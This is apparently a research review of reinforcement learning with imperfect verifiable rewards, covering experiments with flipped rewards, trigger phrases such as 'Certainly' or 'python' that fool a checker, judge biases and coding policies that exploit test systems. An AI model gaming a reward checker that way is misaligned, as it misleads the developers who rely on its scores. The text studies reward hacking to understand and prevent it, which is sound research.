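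Some versions of GRPO subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. Random errors weaken the reward's effect but not the penalty's, so the two balance at a policy closer to the reference. Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. both prove that this lowers the final accuracy, and more training doesn't recover what was lost.

The size of the loss depends on β and on how the model treats the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues assume that each round of training finds the best possible trade-off, which puts the final log-odds of a right answer J/(βσ̃) above those of the reference model. If the reference model is right half the time and β = 1, the policy approaches 100% accuracy without errors but only 88% with a = b = 0.1. At β = 0.1, accuracy exceeds 99.99% in both cases.

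In Rad and colleagues' equation, the penalty has one factor of w(1 − w) and the reward has two, so the penalty matters more when few answers are wrong. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model, the reward and penalty balance at about 93% without errors and 89% with them. Both papers thus predict that errors lower the endpoint, but the size of the predicted drop can differ greatly for the same penalty.

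### Flipped rewards in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and flipped some of the results at random. They trained the model using GRPO, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty, for two passes over 10,239 problems (1,410 updates). The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs and judged by the unaltered tests.

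| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Problems solved | Change from the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. Since all runs were the same length, the results can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

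The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the theory predicts. For a question that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts an initial decline about 15 times slower than the improvement with perfect rewards, yet the model lost more than the error-free run gained. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a failing model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives those answers a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

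A second experiment gives stronger evidence that noisy and perfect rewards can lead to the same final accuracy. Rad and colleagues used PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens, to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% after two passes through the training data, both with perfect rewards and at J = 0.3. It ended at 21–22% at J = 0 and fell to 1–3% at J = −0.1.

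### Which kind of error costs more?

At J = 0.3 in the code experiment, false positives alone reduced the gain more than false negatives alone did. In the first version of their paper, Rad and colleagues linked this to the late-time decay rates. But those rates favour the oracle with only false positives, because w falls as 1/t² under that oracle rather than as 1/t.

The GRPO factor offers a better explanation. The table gives the share of the gradient that remains at J = 0.3.

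| Share of answers that are right | Only false negatives (b = 0.7) | Only false positives (a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.53 |

False positives do more harm than false negatives while the policy is mostly wrong, because they then account for most of the variation in the rewards. This reverses once the policy is mostly right. The model in the code experiment began at 12.8% and never exceeded 21%, so false positives should have done more harm there.

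The factor doesn't predict the sizes of the gains well. At the start of training, it is 0.52 both for the J = 0.7 oracle and for false negatives alone at J = 0.3, but the gains were 5.8 and 3.2 points. Small groups may explain part of this difference, because a group with no accepted answers contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a question 12.8% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one accepted answer 67% of the time with perfect rewards, but only 27% of the time when the oracle rejects 70% of right answers.

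*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite ranking. In GRPO training of two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives did. The GRPO factor would explain this if the models answered most of the problems correctly for much of training, but the task and models also differ from those in the code experiment.

### Errors that affect a whole group

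A random flip can apply to one answer or to every answer in a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two cases on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They flipped test results with 10% probability, drew new flips each time a problem came up, and evaluated the models with the correct tests.

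| What each flip changed | Final reward, Qwen3 8B | Final reward, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips of individual answers or test results did more harm than flips shared by the whole group. The evidence is thin, since most noisy conditions had only one or two runs and the validation set had 90 problems.

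An algebraic reason for the difference is that reversing every reward in a group together reverses every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the oracle does this with probability p, the expected advantages are multiplied by exactly 1 − 2p, however many of the answers are right. At p = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, whereas flipping 0-or-1 rewards separately lowers it to 0.26 when 99% of the answers are right.

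Separate flips also create reward differences between answers that deserve the same reward. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them all a reward of 1, so every advantage remains zero. If each reward instead flips separately with 10% probability, the group has an 81% chance of containing at least one false positive, and the update then reinforces wrong answers picked by chance. These updates cancel on average but add variance.

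Real checkers' errors are partly correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on Qwen2.5's answers to the same question. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of this correlation. Unlike the flips on MBPP, a real checker's mistake can also recur every time a question appears.

### High tolerance in some experiments

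Plesner and colleagues found that whole-group flips lowered reward only slightly over a wide range of error rates. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward of Qwen3 8B was within 1 percentage point of the error-free runs at flip rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, however, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

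Higher error rates clearly hurt performance. The best reward during training fell from 0.900 without errors to 0.817 at a 40% error rate and 0.599 at 50%. At 40%, the share of problems solved in a single attempt fell from 81% to 76%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89%. The model could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably, as one would expect from slower learning.

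At a 50% flip rate, J is zero for the test results, yet the best reward was still above the untrained model's 0.487. The flips did not affect the reward's 0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn the required format.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions. Its best accuracy was 60.0% without errors and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped, compared with 54.0% before training. Each condition had only one run.

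Lv and colleagues trained models on mathematics with PPO and flipped the rewards for some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. It learned nothing at 50%, where J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

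### Large losses in others

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each answer separately and found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The table shows some of their Dr. GRPO results. At J = 0.7 the error rates are a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and at J = 0.3 they are a = 0.3 and b = 0.4.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy at J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
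| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The largest loss, 30.7 points, was for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. J alone clearly doesn't determine the loss. At J = 0.3 on the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. The Llama model even did slightly better at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, so variation between runs probably accounts for some of these differences. (The main purpose of these experiments was to test a correction for known error rates, which recovered part of the loss in most cases.)

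### Why do the losses differ so much?

Training length is one likely reason for the difference. The runs on MBPP made about 33 passes over only 374 training problems. Without errors, Qwen3 8B reached its best result after about 210 of 260 rounds on average, and GLM4 9B after about 160, so the noisy runs had time to catch up. The code experiment of Rad and colleagues made two passes over a much larger set, and its final accuracies still increased with J. Errors that slow learning by the same factor can therefore look harmless in the first setting but lower final accuracy in the second.

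The optimiser may also offset part of the delay. Plesner and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradient size. If errors shrink every gradient by the same factor, Adam largely cancels the reduction. This doesn't work when sampling noise dominates the gradient, because J shrinks only the expected gradient.

Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty and without clipping. All three choices could increase the losses. The fixed length prevents noisy runs from catching up, the penalty lowers the endpoint, and without clipping a few wrong rewards can move the policy further in one update. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilises the updates but doesn't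 remove the bias.

The model family also matters, but not consistently. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment, while Llama-3.2-3B hardly suffered in El Mansouri and colleagues'. On MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 even without reward errors, so some of its apparent sensitivity to errors may come from training that is unstable anyway.

Some of the disagreement concerns errors that aren't random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang ask whether earlier studies found tolerance to errors only because many of their supposedly wrong labels were right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels in one such set, which Zhu and Kang built from a model's apparently wrong answers, were correct. Labels that were actually wrong reduced accuracy at every rate tested. Such a label rewards a particular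 wrong answer that the model tends to give, so the factor J doesn't describe its effect.

### Can more computing power make up for the errors?

If errors only slow training, a longer run should close the accuracy gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by increasing the number of answers per question. The gap persisted, and each increase in computing power helped much less than the one before.

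This is a useful practical result but a weak test of the theory. More answers per question reduce the variance of each update, which helps while sampling noise is the main obstacle. They don't change the expected gradient, which is still multiplied by J or Jσ/σ̃. Rad and colleagues assume very large groups in their theory, and the delay remains in that limit. Testing whether the endpoints are equal would require more updates, without a KL penalty, until both the noisy and the error-free runs levelled off.

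Even that may not be feasible at high accuracy. In the earlier example with a = b = 0.1, GRPO needs nearly 19 times as many updates to bring wrong answers down to 0.01%. The two endpoints are the same in theory, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a less accurate model.

### Gains from purely random rewards

If the oracle accepts right and wrong answers equally often, J and the expected gradient are both zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. They describe three competing explanations for these results.

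**Clipping may favour what the model already tends to do.** Suppose the clipping limit is 20% and the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. A 20% increase would take the probability above 1, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. If random rewards push the token up and down equally often, its probability therefore tends to rise. For a rare token, clipping can block changes in both directions. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of code, which helps it solve mathematics problems, and on this account random rewards strengthen that habit.

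This doesn't contradict the equation for w, which keeps only the largest effect of each update. Rad and colleagues show that for small steps, clipping changes the average path only through terms of order η². At J = 0 the main term is zero, so only these smaller terms remain. But by another study's calculation, the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with any reward might then help it recall answers. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

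The third explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards regardless of model family. The study that questioned the size of the clipping bias also found gains in models other than Qwen. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The dispute also affects how to interpret experiments with partly random rewards. If a model can improve at J = 0, where the rewards carry no information about correctness, an improvement at J = 0.3 may not come from the remaining signal. A control run at J = 0 measures how much the model improves without that signal. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, these runs gained 0.6 points on code and lost 2 to 3 points on GSM8K, so most of the larger gains at positive J must have come from information in the rewards.

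## When does a small error rate lead to the wrong policy?

The bound Gε holds at every step of training, but ε is the disagreement rate under the current policy, which changes with each update. Random errors keep their rates, so they mostly affect the speed of learning as long as J is positive. A systematic false positive can become more common, because training reinforces whatever the oracle rewards. An oracle that misjudges 1% of answers at the start of training may misjudge nearly all answers by the end. The bound still holds then, but it is too large to rule anything out.

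### How training changes the error rate

Let s(y) be the probability that the oracle misjudges answer y, so that ε is the average of s over the policy's answers. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω(y). These factors average 1, because probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update. The error rate therefore changes by

Δε = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any measurable trait of a model's answers. Here the trait is whether the oracle misjudges the answer. The error rate rises if the update favours misjudged answers and falls if it favours correctly judged ones.

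Systematic false positives tend to become more frequent during training, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the policy produce it more often. Systematic false negatives tend to disappear if the policy has another way to answer correctly, since it learns to avoid the correct answers that the oracle rejects.

A trait can also spread without any reward errors if it correlates with correct answers. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong hint shifted the model towards the option it named. After 100 updates with hints that were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint. The covariance, estimated from sampled answers, closely tracked this change during training.

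The same equation limits which traits training can select. In a simulated policy with 16 possible answers per question, a trait that none of the answers had could not spread, however strongly the reward would have favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

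### A three-answer example

Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, each with its own logit. The oracle accepts the right answer 90% of the time, always rejects a plainly wrong answer, and always accepts a wrong answer that contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The table shows one update along the expected gradient with a step size of 0.4.

| Answer | Initial probability | Chance of acceptance | True gradient | Oracle's gradient | Probability after one update |
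|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.9 | +0.250 | +0.200 | 0.540 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.45 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 | 0.410 |
| Wrong, with trigger | 0.05 | 1 | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0.050 |

The oracle wrongly rejects 5% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 5%, so ε is 0.10. Both error rates, a and b, are also 0.10, which gives J = 0.80. The first update seems to work well. It raises accuracy from 50% to 54.0%, compared with 54.5% under a perfect oracle, and raises the trigger answer's probability only from 5.00% to 5.03%.

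However, the wrong answer with the trigger maximises the oracle's reward, earning 1 every time, while the right answer earns 0.9 on average. Mei and colleagues proved that following exact softmax gradients eventually leads to the answer with the highest reward, so this policy must end up giving the trigger answer. The next table follows the same policy for longer, using the small-step approximation.

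| Updates (approximate) | Right | Wrong, with trigger | False-positive rate a | Disagreement rate ε | Oracle's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 860 | 98.7% | 1.1% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 2,700 | 50% | 50% | over 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 99% | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the first several hundred updates, training improves the policy and makes the trigger answer rarer. The gradient for each logit is proportional to that answer's probability, so the common right answer gains much faster than the rare trigger answer. Once the plainly wrong answers have almost disappeared, the trigger answer slowly takes over because its reward is 1 and the right answer's is 0.9. When the two are equally common, the gradient bias has a length of 0.39, which equals the upper bound Gε and exceeds the true gradient's length of 0.35.

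The disagreement rate gives almost no warning, since it is 0.10 at the start and 0.11 when accuracy peaks. The false-positive rate is more informative, reaching 0.85 at the peak because most of the few remaining wrong answers contain the trigger. By then, J has fallen to about 0.05.

Neither defect alone would lead to the wrong policy. If the oracle had only the false negatives, the right answer would still earn the most. If it had only the false positives, the right answer and the trigger answer would both earn 1, and the policy would converge to the right answer because it was more common at the start. When the oracle has both defects, the random false negatives lower the right answer's average reward, so the trigger answer earns more.

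The takeover can be extremely slow. Suppose only the right answer and the trigger answer are left, and the trigger answer has a small probability p. The trigger answer takes roughly 12.5/p updates to become as common as the right answer. At p = 0.0001 that is 125,000 updates, far more than the few hundred or few thousand in a typical run. The final policy therefore depends on when training stops, even though the answer the oracle scores highest never changes.

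### How far can the error rate rise?

A low error rate ε before training limits the error rate afterwards only if the policy stays similar. Each misjudged answer contributes to ε in proportion to its probability, so if no answer becomes more than C times as common, ε can grow at most C-fold. If the trigger answer's probability rises from 5% to 100%, that is a factor of C = 20, and its contribution to ε can grow from 0.05 to 1.

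The KL divergence from the initial policy also limits how much the disagreement rate can rise. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of K has a disagreement rate at most √(K/2) higher, so at K = 0.02 the increase is at most 0.1. But a policy that always gives the trigger answer has a KL divergence of only ln 20, or about 3.0. Over a 1,000-token answer from a language model, that averages 0.003 per token. A model can therefore move to a kind of answer that the oracle misjudges while its average token probabilities change very little.

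### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested these effects in language models by adding known defects to an exact answer checker. The models added and subtracted three to six long decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. This task suits the test because an exact checker can measure true accuracy, and training with correct rewards raises accuracy from about 20% to around 90%. The main runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 updates. Each update in these runs used 64 new questions, with four answers per question.

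The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new questions, judged by the exact checker. At the sampling temperature used in training, the untrained models scored 20.6% (Qwen) and 16.2% (OLMo).

| Defect in the oracle during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
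| Rejects right answers that contain "\[" | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the rejection of "\[" mainly delayed learning, although OLMo also finished with noticeably lower accuracy when the oracle rejected half its correct answers. The last three defects changed what the models learned. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about update 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy levelled off.

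The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, and their arithmetic was mostly correct. Every answer with the word earned full reward, so the models had little left to learn from. With "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented output, so the undeserved reward reinforced a way of answering that didn't solve the problem.

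The models trained with "Certainly" had become less reliable but could still solve the problems. Given 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with correct rewards. The Qwen model trained with "python" solved only 4.0%.

A lower error rate can also lead to a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the tolerance interval, so that the oracle accepted errors on only one side of the true value. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Errors on both sides partly cancel because they push the model's estimates in opposite directions, while one-sided errors consistently push the model to overestimate or underestimate.

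The distinction between delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But the evidence comes from one artificial task with deliberately simple defects, and the outcome for a given defect depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that defect had no effect on it. The same model collapsed under the numerical tolerance at every threshold except a very strict 0.01%, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers and the reward did not favor exact ones.

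### Which triggers cause a collapse?

To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time choosing a different three-token phrase and using an oracle that accepted any answer containing it. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they calculated the conditional advantage, the average advantage of answers containing the phrase under the true reward. A positive value means answers with the phrase are right more often than the model's other answers.

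| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model trained with "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions and never gave an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct arithmetic and led to a plateau, even when they were less common at first. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and the model learned almost as well as with correct rewards.

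Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit that rule. Their products, in the order of the table, are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, yet the third phrase did the least harm and the fourth did the most. The two quantities are more useful separately. Initial frequency affects whether a harmful trigger becomes common, and conditional advantage affects whether the behaviour that comes with it is compatible with correct answers.

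The three-answer example suggests why a trigger can disappear even though the oracle always rewards it. Right answers without the trigger earn the same reward, and if they are more common, they gain probability faster. The example also suggests that such a trigger might return in a longer run if the oracle rejects some right answers. The phrase experiments don't test this, because they lasted at most 300 updates and had no false negatives.

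The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the oracle accepted only 80% of wrong answers containing "python", learning was much slower, but the models no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. This may be because an 80% chance of reward is better than what a model gets when it is right 20% of the time, but worse than the certain reward for a right answer. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was close to normal.

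### How often does training need a trusted oracle?

If an exact oracle is available but impractical to use for every update, a trainer can use it for only some. Egashira and colleagues found that using it for one update in ten was enough to make training that would have plateaued merely slower. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it for every second update, because with one in ten the model still collapsed, only slightly more slowly.

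In most cases, the trigger remained in the model's answers and the faulty oracle's false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once the faulty oracle accepted every answer, its updates contributed nothing, and in effect only the exact oracle trained the model. This explains why occasional correct rewards are enough when the trigger is compatible with right answers. With a harmful trigger, the faulty updates undo what the model learned from the exact oracle, until the model learns to include the trigger and still answer correctly.

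### Drifting error rates in real oracles

Real oracles show similar patterns, although researchers usually know less about their defects. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judged competition mathematics and gave a reward of 0 or 1. Ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed. Most of these five settled on a kind of worthless answer within about 170 updates. The judge had the same defects in every run, so chance must have affected whether the policy found and exploited one. A developer who tested this judge with a single run would have had an even chance of seeing no problem.

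The time a policy takes to find a defect also varies. When other researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two. Policies can exploit even a deterministic program if it checks the wrong property. In a logic task, the reward from one such checker began to diverge from the true reward after about 250 updates.

Several studies have measured the error rate as it changes. The clearest drift comes from oracles that depend on a model's own judgement:

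- A run that used the majority answer of the policy's own samples as the correct answer began with about 80% of rewards correct. Within about 260 updates this fell to 48%, while the training reward kept rising.
- A weak judge of medical answers scored them against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.
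- A verifier that had no answer key recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. This comparison did not involve training, so it shows only that better models can make more convincing mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi caution that it is still mostly a hypothesis that the error rate grows for oracles with an answer key. They found no study that directly measured how often static tests underestimate exploitable errors in training.

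Experiments on coding tasks support the idea that the initial frequency of exploits matters. Researchers first trained six models to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which earned their reward by exploiting the test system. Two of the six began to exploit it within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the imitation step also learned to exploit the tests, but their performance only levelled off. The samples are too small to show that imitation made exploitation more likely, but the results suggest that even a few examples of exploitation can affect how bad the outcome is.

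### Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger

Wrong rewards become common only if the policy can find a behaviour that earns them on many questions. For some systematic errors, no such behaviour exists. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the tests for a programming task may accept certain wrong programs every time. Each task's tests have their own gaps, so a program that exploits one gap usually doesn't help on the next task.

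According to Gupta and Joshi, such errors raised the training reward by about 8.4 points in Zhang's experiments but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 updates. A model trained for much longer on the same few tasks might still memorise their particular gaps.

Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. For each question with such a key, the oracle rejects every right answer and accepts a common wrong one. If 60% of the model's wrong answers match the key, then a = 0.6, b = 1 and J = −0.6 for that question. Training makes this mistake more likely, even if J is positive on average. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with keys taken from the model's own errors, the average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when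 all of them were. The trained models also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts.

The loss was gradual because each wrong answer key rewarded one mistake on one question, and the mistakes had little in common. The pattern could change if the wrong keys shared a cause. If every key in a set of geometry problems had radius and diameter swapped, the model could learn the swap as a general rule and earn the reward on new problems of the same type.

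Systematic false negatives can also lower the final accuracy when the policy cannot avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues used an oracle that rejected English answers, their Qwen model avoided the false negatives by switching to Chinese. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, all the model's answers there earn 0, and it can improve in that subject only through what it learns elsewhere.

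### Worst-case theory

Theorists studied corrupted rewards before RLVR existed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

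Their first theorem shows that without assumptions about the corruption, no learning method can do well on every task. Each task has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two tasks apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two tasks add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. A method's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, and any method's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst method.

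The second theorem assumes that very few states are corrupt. It also assumes an otherwise easy task, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt but only two are. One has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.01, and the other has these values reversed. With all 100 states weighted equally, the average reward error is about 0.02. An agent that maximises the observed reward still goes to the first corrupt state and stays there, so it earns 0.99 less true reward per step than the best policy.

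The average error is small only for an agent that visits all states equally often. The trained agent spends all its time in a single state, where the error is 0.99. If the error were at most 0.02 in every state, the agent would lose at most 0.04 per step, because the observed reward could be at most 0.02 too high in the state it prefers and at most 0.02 too low in the best state. Everitt and colleagues point out that this limit does not hold in any of their examples, though it may seem natural, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and almost no true value.

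An agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt doesn't necessarily do better. Everitt and colleagues prove the same loss for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. If the agent can observe a state's reward only from within that state, it has no other observation to contradict a falsely high one. If it can instead observe each state's reward from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt, a majority vote always gives the true reward. For language models, several judges could supply these votes only if their errors were sufficiently different. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges shared so many errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

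These theorems describe agents that fully maximise their reward, whereas gradient training may stop long before that. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improved true performance up to a critical point and then reduced it. The paper derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the decline, and bounds the reward lost by doing so. In the three-answer example, the best time to stop would be around update 860. A developer who watched only the oracle's average reward would see it rise from 0.90 to 1.00 after that point, while true accuracy fell from 98.7% to almost zero.

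## Can reward errors be harmless or even useful?

An oracle that misjudges a tenth of the answers can train a policy to be wrong every time, as in the earlier three-answer example. Other errors of that size hardly affect training, and some speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the growth of the true reward during training. The classification depends on the policy as well as the oracle, because a wrong score affects training more when the policy gives that answer often.

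### How an answer gains probability

The theory covers a single question with a finite set of answers. Each answer y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product φ(y)·θ. Training takes very small steps along the exact gradient of the oracle's expected reward, so there is no sampling noise.

Two steps give the rate at which a logit changes:

1. The score function of an answer z is φ(z) minus the policy's average feature vector. Substituting this into the policy-gradient identity gives the gradient Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z), where A(z) is the advantage of z under the oracle's reward.
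2. The parameters move along this gradient, so the logit of y changes at the rate φ(y)·Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z).

Separating the term for y itself gives

d(logit of y)/dt = π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where the sum runs over all the other answers. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the sum vanishes and only π(y) A(y) remains. An answer's logit then rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

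### Errors that barely matter

The first benign kind of error is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average reward. If the average essay scores 0.5, it makes little difference whether a bad essay scores 0.1 or 0.3. Its advantage is negative either way and stays negative, because exact gradient training never lowers the average oracle reward. The error does matter if the underrated answer is the best one, or if the misscored answer shares features with high-scoring answers, because reinforcing those answers also raises its logit.

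This category is of little use when rewards are 0 or 1. A false positive earns the maximum reward, so it can't be below average, and a false negative always affects an answer with the highest true reward.

The second benign kind is an error on answers that the initial policy rarely gives. The paper compares two runs from the same starting point, one trained on the oracle's rewards and one on the true rewards. Let P₀ be the initial probability of all misjudged answers together, Δ the largest reward error and B the length of the longest feature vector. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. It stays at or below δ until time T if

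P₀ ≤ 2δ / (Δ e^(10B²T))

The exponent has two sources. The probability of the misjudged answers can grow by a factor of at most e^(4B²T), and a gap between the two runs can grow by a factor of e^(6B²T). Between these two steps, the proof uses the linear bound again, with G = 2B.

The condition tightens exponentially with training time, which is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. For B = Δ = 1, δ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.4, P₀ must be below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a run of 5 updates and below 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for 25 updates. Real tolerance is much greater. In the earlier three-answer example, the trigger answer took over only after thousands of updates. A rare error may therefore be harmless only until training has run long enough.

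### When underrating a mediocre answer helps

Suppose a question has one best answer, one mediocre answer and several bad ones, and the policy gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on the true rewards can then stall:

1. The mediocre answer is better than average and common, so its logit rises faster than the best answer's.
2. The best answer loses probability, even though it has the larger advantage.
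3. Once the policy nearly always gives the mediocre answer, the average reward is close to that answer's reward. Its advantage is then almost zero, the best answer is very rare, and all the logits change slowly.

An oracle that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents the first step. The best answer still has the highest score, so the error doesn't change which policy is optimal.

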